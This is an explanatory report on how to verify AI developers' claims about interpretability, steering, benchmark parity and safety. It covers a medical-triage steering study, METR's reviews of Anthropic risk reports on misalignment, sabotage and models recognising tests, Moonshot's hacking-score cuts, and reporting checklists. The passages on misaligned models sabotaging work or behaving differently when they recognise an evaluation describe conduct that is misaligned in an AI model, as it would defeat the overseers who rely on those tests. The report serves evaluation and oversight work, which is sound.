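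The scoring adds more noise. Software counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", so it would miss "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Also, 21 of the 132 hazards concerned privacy, for which urgent medical care may not be the right advice. With a better list of phrases, Steerling-8B's unsteered detections rose from 51 to 62 of all 144 hazards, and Qwen's from 65 to 105. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally, but steering could change a model's phrasing without changing its advice.

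The choice of concepts also made this an unfair test of steering by meaning. The model's 33,732 known concepts come from Atlas, which covers web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, though Basu and colleagues describe them as medical. The software chose 20 concepts by the size of the difference in activation between groups, regardless of their labels or which group had the higher value. Some of the 20 may therefore have been more active in the missed cases, and turning those up would push the model the wrong way. A user would more likely search for a concept such as "allergic reaction" and amplify it.

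Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the concepts contributing almost nothing to the model's output, since 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. That doesn't follow, because the remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts per case, and Guide Labs designed the model to use at most 32 known concepts at a time.

The study has a random control, an important strength that Guide Labs' tests lack. Without that control, readers might have credited the hazard concepts with correcting 17 misses. The prompting condition is less useful because its results appear only in a chart, without numbers.

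### Which of Guide Labs' claims it affects

Guide Labs wrote in its announcement that if predictions flow through concepts, editing those concepts "actually changes what the model does". The study by Basu and colleagues is weak evidence against this for one kind of edit, overriding activations in the concept layer. Nguyen's suppression example also worked on that layer, but his scores and those in the August paper come from injecting directions into earlier layers, which Basu and colleagues did not test. Their results therefore don't contradict the evidence that injection can change the subject of a text, and they don't address the reduction in harmful outputs.

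The announcement did not mention medical triage or any other clinical task, but two days later Nguyen gave a health assistant as an example of a system that needs this kind of control. The study bears most directly on a later claim by Madsen and colleagues, who wrote in August that users can diagnose an output and "correct the behavior through concept steering without retraining". Catching a missed hazard is a correction of this kind, but the paper's steering scores measure only whether a text expresses a concept and reads well, not whether steering corrected a wrong answer.

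Guide Labs did not respond to the study in its posts up to June 2026. Basu and colleagues have published their code, the physician-written cases and the models' outputs, so the company or anyone else could repeat the test and add the missing unsteered run.

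## Checking a claim that a model is safe to release

A safety claim predicts what will happen after a model is released, when some users will try to misuse it. Nobody can observe that in advance, as they can a model's performance on a benchmark, so the developer has to argue for the claim in steps, and a checker has to examine each step.

### The chain of a safety claim

A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular serious harm, in which case the model needs no safeguards against it. Or the developer can accept that the model may have the ability and argue that safeguards, or the model's own good behaviour, will prevent the harm. The table lists the steps in the full argument.

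| Link | What the developer should state | What a failure looks like in a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who could cause which harm, and how the model would contribute | A heading such as "biology", with no account of who would do what |
| Test | Which ability or tendency the test measures, and how it bears on the threat | A quiz score offered as evidence about laboratory work |
| Elicitation | The tools, attempts, prompts and extra training used, and which safeguards were on | A low score with no account of how hard the testers tried |
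| Threshold | The result that would have changed the conclusion | A column of scores, then a statement that the model is below the critical level |
| Safeguards | What they block, how often they fail and how the developer would notice | A list of safeguards without error rates |
| Remaining risk | How the evidence adds up to the conclusion, and what could still go wrong | The word "low", without the reasoning |

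A developer can define the threat too narrowly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this could also be dangerous.

A test can also be too easy to show a change. In its system card for o3, OpenAI reported that the model scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that the test's maker, SecureBio, later ran both models in a harder format, where the model must pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's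 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format after the card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but readers of the card had no sign that o3 had improved.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a developer that allows one attempt per test will report 5%, but a user who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The developer may also have tested the model with its safeguards on, so a low score could reflect refusals rather than inability. In tests of a model's tendencies, good elicitation means using scenarios realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

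Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content, then revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk for the worse. A developer can therefore list a safeguard in good faith while it isn't working, so a system card should describe how the company checks that its safeguards are running.

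The last step requires a judgement about scale. If none of 1,000 test conversations shows a harmful behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar conversations would include about 3,000 cases. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm, and a developer that considers it acceptable has to explain why.

### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned much of this chain into a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, but not red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Like CONSORT, it assesses the reporting, not the quality of the test.

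| Group | What the report should contain | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat, the results that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | 3 |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | Number and type of questions, how the team wrote and checked the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | 9 |
| Model elicitation | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, and elicitation methods | 3 |
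| Model performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | 3 |
| Baseline performance | Human scores and who the people were, or a reason for having none and another comparison | 5 |
| Results interpretation | Overall conclusion and its evidence, falsification conditions, predictions, time allowed for interpretation, and disagreements | 5 |

There are 28 criteria, but some are alternatives. Three apply only to human graders, three only to a grading model, and two only when there is no human baseline. A benchmark with one kind of grader therefore has at most 23 to meet.

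Each criterion has a list of minimum elements and a list of further elements. A report partially satisfies the criterion if it includes everything on the minimum list, and fully satisfies it if it also includes all or most of the second list. A developer may leave out details that would help people build weapons and still get credit if an independent body has seen them and the report includes that body's statement.

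STREAM asks for human baselines because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how experts do on the same questions. A report also has to describe the participants and how the testers got them to perform well. Unpaid biology students would be an easier baseline to beat than virologists given a week and a cash prize.

The second criterion in the last group is whether the developer stated what evidence would have falsified its conclusion and registered those conditions in advance. For example, a developer could write that it would have treated the model as dangerous if the model had beaten the experts' average on two of four named tests, and that it registered this rule before testing the final version. The rule has to cover the tests together because a model may beat the experts' average on only some of them.

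### How three developers scored

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, choosing ones that were among the most detailed at the time. For most benchmarks, two analysts worked independently before the whole team settled disagreements. Each company's safety team could object to the results.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly | Done well | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
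| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one laboratory-protocol test, 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions | Explained why it changed the protocol test from multiple choice to open answers | The likely effect of using the easier virology format |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any benchmark | Gave human scores for the virology test | A sample from a private 33-question test on bioweapons |
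| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any benchmark | Gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | Human scores |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned at least partial credit on at least one benchmark, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. The developers could therefore improve their reports a lot by copying each other. No report met the other seven criteria, which included providing sample questions, full details of elicitation and concrete falsification conditions. An outsider could not check how hard any of the three companies had tried to draw out dangerous abilities, or what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

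The Gemini report shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how close the model was to an expert. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took a harder version. Expert-level answers in a quiz don't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon, but a developer can't use these scores to argue that the model lacks expert knowledge.

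McCaslin and Righetti graded the companies against STREAM, a standard they had helped write. The companies had written all three reports before the standard existed. The scores are good evidence about the reports of spring 2025 but weak evidence about the longer system cards of late 2026.

### Explaining why the results imply safety

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, made a related criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results that often looked strong, but usually did not explain why those results indicated that the models were safe. He also thought the companies were eliciting too little of their models' ability and disclosing too little for outsiders to judge the size of the shortfall.

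A company might say that it made its tests easy on purpose, to give early warning, so a high score doesn't mean the model is dangerous. That is reasonable, but the company then needs other evidence that the model is safe, and has to say what that evidence is.

Some later documents set out the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", so a reader who doubts the conclusion can identify the claim they reject. It then lists limitations, including that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring during training and use, and its adversarial audits, along with the weaknesses of each.

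Someone checking a safety claim should record separately whether the conclusion is plausible and whether the developer's evidence supports it. Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR found the survey's sample too small and its answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

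### METR's October 2026 review

Three METR researchers reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

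The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, so a developer can't carry it over to the next release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is.

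Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods in the August report would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious objection, because a test that nearly always gives the same answer provides little information. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. An assessment would conclude "low" 95% of the time if the risk really were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. After reading that conclusion, the reader should be only 84% sure:

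0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.84

If assessors would wrongly conclude "low" only 10% of the time, the reader should be 97% sure that conclusion is correct. A developer can estimate this error rate by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether its assessors find the problem without being told which model they have.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking their text.

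### What withheld evidence does to a claim

When a developer withholds evidence, readers can't recheck the conclusion or tell whether the missing evidence would support or weaken it. In the October review, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. The public version said that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and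 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most, which was whether the factor exceeded 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day, after getting much wider access to the company. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

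That is a legitimate reason, and so is keeping details of weapons secret, but the public still has to take the claim on trust. METR reduced this problem by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its agreement with Anthropic also let it disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. A developer can do the same in a system card by marking each omission, giving the reason, saying which conclusion depends on the omitted material and naming an outside body that has seen it. If a card doesn't disclose its omissions, readers have no way of knowing that evidence is missing.

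### Worked example: Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's scores on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The last column shows how many tasks each score would represent if the test had 21 tasks.

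| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages match a whole number of tasks out of 21, which would be very unlikely if the test had, say, 50 or 100 tasks. It could have 42 or another multiple of 21, but if it has 21 and each model took it once, the released model solved two fewer tasks than the uncut version. Even if those were the only two tasks on which they differed, the p-value would be 0.5, so the drop could easily be luck. The rise from 7 to 17 tasks is unlikely to be luck, because two equally good models would differ by that much less than 1% of the time.

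Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro is the right way to measure the effect of the cuts, provided that the rest of their training was the same. The comparison with K3 is confounded, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing power used for later training. The score rose by 47.7 points with the cuts and would have risen by 57.2 without them, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain.

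*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a news report, opens by saying that Moonshot has reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its newest model. Readers could easily miss that the reduction is relative to a version only Moonshot has, and that the new model's score is more than double that of the model people were already using.

Moonshot also gave something like a threshold: it aimed not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot could have met this aim without any cuts, as long as the best closed models were ahead. If it covers only models that people can freely download, the cuts matter a lot on Moonshot's test, because they took the model from just above DeepSeek's score to just below it. On a test of 21 tasks, that final gap would be a single task.

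An outside test suggests that K3.1 Pro did extend the frontier for open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI describes it in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. The result doesn't show that K3.1 Pro extended the overall frontier, because Mythos 5 came out in June and is not Anthropic's most capable model. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

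In October, Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can check some parts of the claim.

| Question | Can an outsider with the weights test it? |
|---|---|
| How well does the released model find and exploit flaws? | Yes, on public or government tests |
| Is it more capable than K3? | Yes, by running both models in the same setup |
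| Is it still good at ordinary coding? | Yes, but only the uncut version's scores would show whether the cuts did any harm |
| Did the uncut version score 90.5%? | No, without that version and Moonshot's tasks |
| Did removing the material cause the drop? | No, without the uncut version or the training data |
| Would further training restore the lost ability? | Yes, but only a body with strong security should try |

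Independent baselines already exist for the comparison with K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by AISI and its American counterpart, including the ExploitBench benchmark. TechInformed reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading US models got to step 28.5. Running K3.1 Pro through the same attack would show how far it has closed that gap, without relying on Moonshot's test.

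For an open model, the last question in the table matters most. AISI warns that once a model's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. Removing training material may hold up better than teaching a model to refuse, since the model never learns some of what an attacker would need. But anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, so Moonshot's 81% score applies only to the model as released. A government institute could measure how much it costs to bring the score back to 90.5% and publish the cost without the method. Moonshot could help by lending the institute the uncut version and the in-house test, and by publishing the number of tasks and which ones each version solved.

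## Reporting checklists for model releases

Moonshot didn't publish the number of tasks behind its hacking score, so readers have to guess it from the percentages. A reporting checklist has a separate item for each such detail, so readers can see when a developer omits one. Several groups have written general checklists for AI evaluations since 2025, and two audits have measured how often developers already publish the information such checklists cover.

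### Four general formats

Dhar and colleagues designed EvalCards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate project with a confusingly similar name. NIST, the US standards agency, introduces its draft guide AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Evals Consensus project looks for practices that evaluators from different sectors can agree on. It launched its first guidance in June 2026, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

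| Format | Who uses it, and when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | The developer, at release | Input and output types, languages tested, benchmark scores with metrics and prompting methods, safety tests, outside risk assessments |
| Evaluation Cards | Software, after results are public | 28 fields on the benchmark, the test run and who reported the score |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | The evaluator, before, during and after a test | Choosing benchmarks, running them, analysing and reporting the results |
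| Evals Consensus guidance | The evaluator, for as long as the evaluation is in use | Building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations |

Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in an EvalCard for each of three released models by searching technical reports, blogs and developer documentation. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found no metric for any of the 13 benchmarks and no list of the languages Google tested. For the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, they found a metric for all nine capability benchmarks, but often only by looking up other papers. Its developer reported safety as a single average of 80.6 across six datasets. A model could get that average by scoring 95 on five of them and less than 9 on the sixth.

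The card that Dhar and colleagues filled in for Qwen3-4B-Base lists a score of 81.2% on an instruction-following test. That is suspiciously high for a base model, so they may have entered scores from the chat version. This possible mistake suggests that developers should fill in the form themselves. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and say its usefulness still needs testing. The form has no field for the number of questions or the margin of error, so a reader couldn't use a completed card to check a parity claim.

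Evaluation Cards require much less work from developers because software assembles them from existing collections of benchmark descriptions, test results and model details. The software also traces each score to its source. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a smaller set of problems, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Each card flags missing settings and scores that differ between reporters, but does not grade the developer. Software can't recover unpublished decisions, such as a success threshold chosen before the test, and Reuel and colleagues leave those to preregistration.

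NIST's draft is a guide for technical staff and does not include a form to fill in. The agency released it on 30 January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and describes the practices in it as preliminary and voluntary. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to treat behavioural safety as a separate kind of evaluation and to consider readers without technical training.

Evals Consensus used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project as in effect a preregistered protocol, so the organisers committed to a procedure before they knew which practices would get support. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement accompanying the guidance. Their agreement is a good sign that evaluators will accept the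 practices, but it isn't evidence that the practices make reports more accurate.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues applied their software to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They report 101,843 results in the abstract and 101,955 in the main text. Each entry in the table is one model's result on one metric of one benchmark.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries that lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
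| Basic settings filled in where both the developer and an outsider reported (180 model-benchmark pairs) | 0.0% by developers, 16.6% by outsiders |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Model-benchmark pairs with only one reporting party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of scores from several organisations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |
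| Benchmarks with a link to a preregistered plan | 0 of 635 |

The 96.5% is the share of results with missing basic settings, not the share that can't be reproduced. For ordinary benchmarks, those settings are only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Some of the missing values may be in the developers' own reports, since the software takes many results from leaderboards, which may leave settings out. Temperature also doesn't matter in tests where software compares the probabilities of fixed answers. An entry with both settings may still lack the exact prompt, so it isn't necessarily reproducible.

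The comparison between developers and outsiders is more informative because it covers the same models and benchmarks. Part of the gap may arise because outside testers often use standard software that logs the settings automatically, and Reuel and colleagues' system can read those logs into the database.

The two lowest figures are weak evidence about what evaluators do. A median of 10.7% is about three of the 28 fields, but many of the fields come from a collection that had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark almost certainly lacks one. The preregistration link field is empty for every benchmark, but it appears to belong to the platform itself, so it may be empty because none of the source collections records such links. The zero confirms the figure in the funding appeal for PRML but doesn't show that nobody registered a plan.

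The most important result for verifying a claim is that 98.2% of pairs have a score from only one party. About 900 pairs have a second party's score to compare with the original, and in 7.2% of those the two scores differed by more than the threshold. The 51.9% figure comes from 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric, presumably the cases that allowed a direct comparison. Neither percentage applies to benchmark scores in general, because outsiders choose which results to repeat.

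A difference above 5% isn't necessarily an error, because Reuel and colleagues use the same threshold for every benchmark and ignore chance variation. On a test with 30 questions, two answers are worth 6.7 points, so a model could exceed the threshold by luck.

In a database of public benchmarks, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, compared with 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety tests in system cards are private and would not appear in such a database, so the 0.8% figure doesn't show that outsiders have checked most of those tests.

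### Forty technical reports

Türkoğlu examined the technical reports that developers publish with open-weight models. He started from 171 types of language model in a widely used software library run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The library's documentation linked to papers for 91 of them. He drew 40 papers at random, balanced by year, from the 64 that met his criteria. The sample probably makes reporting look better than it is because it excludes the 80 types without a linked paper, which are the least documented.

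| What the report contains | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| At least one claim of a new architecture or training method | 28 of 40 |
| A controlled test of at least one such claim | 11 of those 28 |
| A controlled test of every such claim | 4 of those 28 |
| More than one training run, or the spread across runs | 4 of 40 |
| All comparison models rerun under one setup | 8 of 40 |
| Some or all comparison scores copied from elsewhere | 22 of 40 |
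| Any third-party evaluation | 8 of 40 |
| Number of training tokens | 29 of 40 |
| Computing power used | 12 of 40 |
| Full mixture of training data | 2 of 40 |
| Data mixture, tokens and computing power together | 1 of 40 |

The 28 reports contain 73 claims, of which 19 had a controlled test, 20 had a confounded comparison and 34 had neither. The LongCat-Flash report alone contains nine of the 27 claims from 2025, and none of those nine had a controlled test. Türkoğlu sees no clear trend over time.

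Narang and colleagues tried many proposed changes to the standard language-model design in one shared setup and found that most didn't improve performance. A model that scores well may therefore include changes that contribute nothing, which makes it more important to test claims that a change helped.

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for release reports:

1. Test anything the report calls new by comparing otherwise identical models with and without it, or admit that nobody did.
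2. Report more than one run, or say that the result comes from a single run.
3. Rerun the comparison models under one setup, and mark any copied scores.
4. Make the model available for outside evaluation, and report any third-party results.
5. Report the data mixture, the number of tokens and the computing power.
6. Separate new parts from borrowed ones, credit the origin of each borrowed part, and put the established name beside any new name.
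7. Describe how the code differs from that of the most similar public model.

Türkoğlu measured how often reports met the first five rules, and no report met more than three. The OLMoE paper tested all four of its novelty claims with controlled comparisons, included its own runs of the rival models, and disclosed its data, tokens and computing power. But it did not state the number of runs or report an outside evaluation. The Mistral 7B paper included its own runs of the rival models and reported an outside evaluation, but disclosed nothing about the training data. Türkoğlu supports rules 6 and 7 only by argument, and found no case of a developer hiding a borrowed part behind a new name.

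### Language models as coders

Türkoğlu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each report independently and answer the same questions. They had to support every answer with a word-for-word quotation, and a script checked that the quotation was in the report. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. No person has checked the results.

The script catches invented quotations but doesn't check whether a coder understood a real one. The study may also undercount good practice. When the script couldn't find the quotation for an answer, the answer fell to the lowest level, such as "no comparison". The same thing would happen if both models missed an experiment in an appendix.

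The two coders often disagreed about what counted as a novelty claim. Both listed 51 claims, and another 53 appeared on only one coder's list. On the 51 shared claims, their agreement about the quality of the evidence was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure leaves out disagreements over which claims to include, so agreement on the whole task was lower.

The main finding doesn't depend much on the third model, Grok. The first two coders agreed fully on 40 of the final 73 claims, and 12 of those 40 (30%) had a controlled test. Of the 33 claims that Grok settled, 21% had one. The finding that only two reports fully described their data is much less certain, because agreement on that question was only 0.30. Türkoğlu published every claim with its quotation and page number, so someone could easily improve the study by reading a random sample of the claims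 by hand.

### What the formats leave out

EvalCards has no field for interpretability or steerability. Dhar and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean whether readers can understand the evaluation report. None of the item groups in Evaluation Cards mentions interpretability or steerability claims.

NIST's draft covers automated benchmarks, so its advice could apply to a steering test with fixed prompts and a model as judge, but it would be less useful for a study in which people check concept labels. The International Network's guide, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), excludes the design of new evaluations. But interpretability has few standard tests, so a developer will usually have to design one. The guide also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, though many safety claims depend on such attempts.

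Türkoğlu's first rule is the closest to what is needed to verify an interpretability claim. It requires a comparison between models with and without a new part, such as a concept bottleneck. That comparison would show how much the bottleneck reduces performance, but not whether its labels are right.

### A checklist for four kinds of claim

The checklist below combines items from these formats with items from research on each kind of claim. Items marked "new" are proposals that don't come from a published format. For every item, the developer should give the information or write "not done" rather than tick a box, because nobody can check a tick.

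| No. | What to report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| | **Any claim** | |
| 1 | The exact wording of the claim and the model version it applies to | STREAM (version) |
| 2 | The result that would have counted against the claim, with a link to a dated plan | STREAM, PREP-Eval |
| 3 | Every test run for the claim, including those the announcement omits | CONSORT |
| 4 | The metric, prompts and sampling settings for each score | Dhar and colleagues, Reuel and colleagues |
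| 5 | The number of training runs and repeated tests | Türkoğlu (training runs) |
| 6 | Who ran each test, and where to dispute a result | Dhar and colleagues |
| 7 | What the developer withheld, why, and which outside body has seen it | STREAM |
| | **Benchmark parity** | |
| 8 | The parity margin and the date the developer fixed it | New |
| 9 | The number of questions and a confidence interval for the difference | Miller |
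| 10 | Each comparator's release date, and whether its score is rerun or copied | Türkoğlu (date new) |
| | **Interpretability** | |
| 11 | What "interpretable" means, with a formula or threshold | New |
| 12 | The share of the output that labelled parts explain, separate from unlabelled parts | New |
| 13 | The same measurements on a random or untrained control | Adebayo and colleagues |
| 14 | How the developer checked the labels, and the share of detections that are right | New |
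| 15 | Performance with and without the interpretable part, at the same size and on the same data | Türkoğlu |
| | **Steerability** | |
| 16 | Success and damage for randomly drawn concepts, at several strengths | New |
| 17 | Results for random concepts and for a second unsteered run | Basu and colleagues (second run new) |
| 18 | Results for the same request made in the prompt | AxBench |
| | **Safety** | |
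| 19 | The threat, and how the test bears on it | STREAM |
| 20 | The tools, attempts and extra training used to draw out the ability, and which safeguards were on | STREAM |
| 21 | How often the safeguards fail or block harmless requests, and how the developer would notice a failure | New |

A developer needs to fill in only items 1–7 and the group for the kind of claim it makes. A developer that claims only parity would fill in ten items.

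### The checklist applied to Steerling-8B

The next table covers the 14 items that can be answered clearly from Guide Labs' documents up to August 2026. The last column shows whether someone outside the company could supply what is missing.

| No. | What Guide Labs reported | Could outsiders fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No registered plan | No |
| 3 | Scores on two programming tests, but outside the comparison with other models | No: only the company knows what else it ran |
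| 8 | "Within about 10%", stated only alongside the results | No: too late to fix a margin in advance |
| 9 | No confidence intervals | Yes |
| 10 | Copied scores, two sets of which seem to come from a different paper than the one credited | Yes, by rerunning the comparators |
| 11 | Five conditions, which were not in the announcement | No gap |
| 12 | 85–89% for labelled and unlabelled concepts together | Yes |
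| 13 | A comparison with random directions, for the discovered concepts only | Yes |
| 14 | A human study of 34 concept names, but no share of correct detections | Yes, by reading a sample |
| 15 | A comparison using smaller models | No, without the training data and a very large computing budget |
| 16 | Concept and quality scores for 72 random concepts, without a range of strengths | Yes |
| 17 | No random control or second unsteered run | Yes |
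| 18 | A comparison with prompting for one version of the model | Yes |
| 21 | A fall in harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, but no refusal rate on harmless requests | Yes |

Outsiders could fill nine of the 13 gaps, mostly because Guide Labs published the weights. They could do much less with a closed model.

Writing a plan and setting a parity margin would have taken Guide Labs almost no effort, but no one can add them after the results are known. The company can still register both for its next model. It could also fill the gap in item 3 at any time by listing the other tests it ran.

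### The case against more checklists

A developer could fill in every item on a checklist and still mislead its readers. Türkoğlu makes this point about model cards, which can be complete even when readers cannot assess the developer's novelty claims. Automatic checks are also easy to satisfy. On an ordinary benchmark, a developer could remove Evaluation Cards' reproducibility warning by publishing the temperature and the answer limit, without revealing its prompts.

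Asking for specific information reduces this problem, because outsiders can test a stated margin or error rate and disprove it. A developer can still leave an embarrassing test off the list. Someone also has to check the answers. Medical journals that endorsed CONSORT without enforcing it often published papers that broke its rules. Dhar and colleagues suggest that each card link to a form for disputing results, name the team responsible and give a deadline for its response. They found no such structured process for any of the three models they examined.

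UK AISI writes that members of the International Network consider report templates an effective way to make evaluations transparent. This is useful expert opinion, but a trial would provide better evidence. Researchers could give some readers a completed checklist and others an ordinary system card, then compare how many unsupported claims each group finds. Dhar and colleagues propose a similar study that would also measure how much work the checklist creates.

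The work matters most to small developers, who may not be able to afford a second training run, such as the one Guide Labs would need for a full-size comparison under item 15. But many other items cost little. If Guide Labs generated one text for each of its 72 test concepts, as before, a random control would take only about 9,200 more tokens. Dhar and colleagues say that a reporting format shouldn't force developers to run expensive evaluations, and Türkoğlu accepts a statement that a test was not done.

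Türkoğlu concedes that a claim marked as untested looks weaker than one presented without comment. A small company that fills in the checklist honestly could therefore lose customers to a rival that leaves it blank. This is a good reason to ask every developer to use the same form and to treat a blank as "not done".

Only a few items, mainly 4, 19 and 20, involve hazardous details. A developer can report the number of questions, the confidence interval and the false-alarm rate without helping anyone build a weapon. When a developer withholds details, item 7 follows STREAM in letting an outside body vouch for them. This makes it harder to hide an inconvenient result by calling it hazardous.

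The number of formats is itself a problem, because a company that tried to follow them all would enter the same facts many times. Reuel and colleagues compare their format with 15 earlier formats and tools, including *Audit Cards* (2025), which covers the auditor's identity and access. Government bodies keep adding more. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives Canadian advice on that question, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST had released another draft framework by 10 August, little more than six months after AI 800-2.

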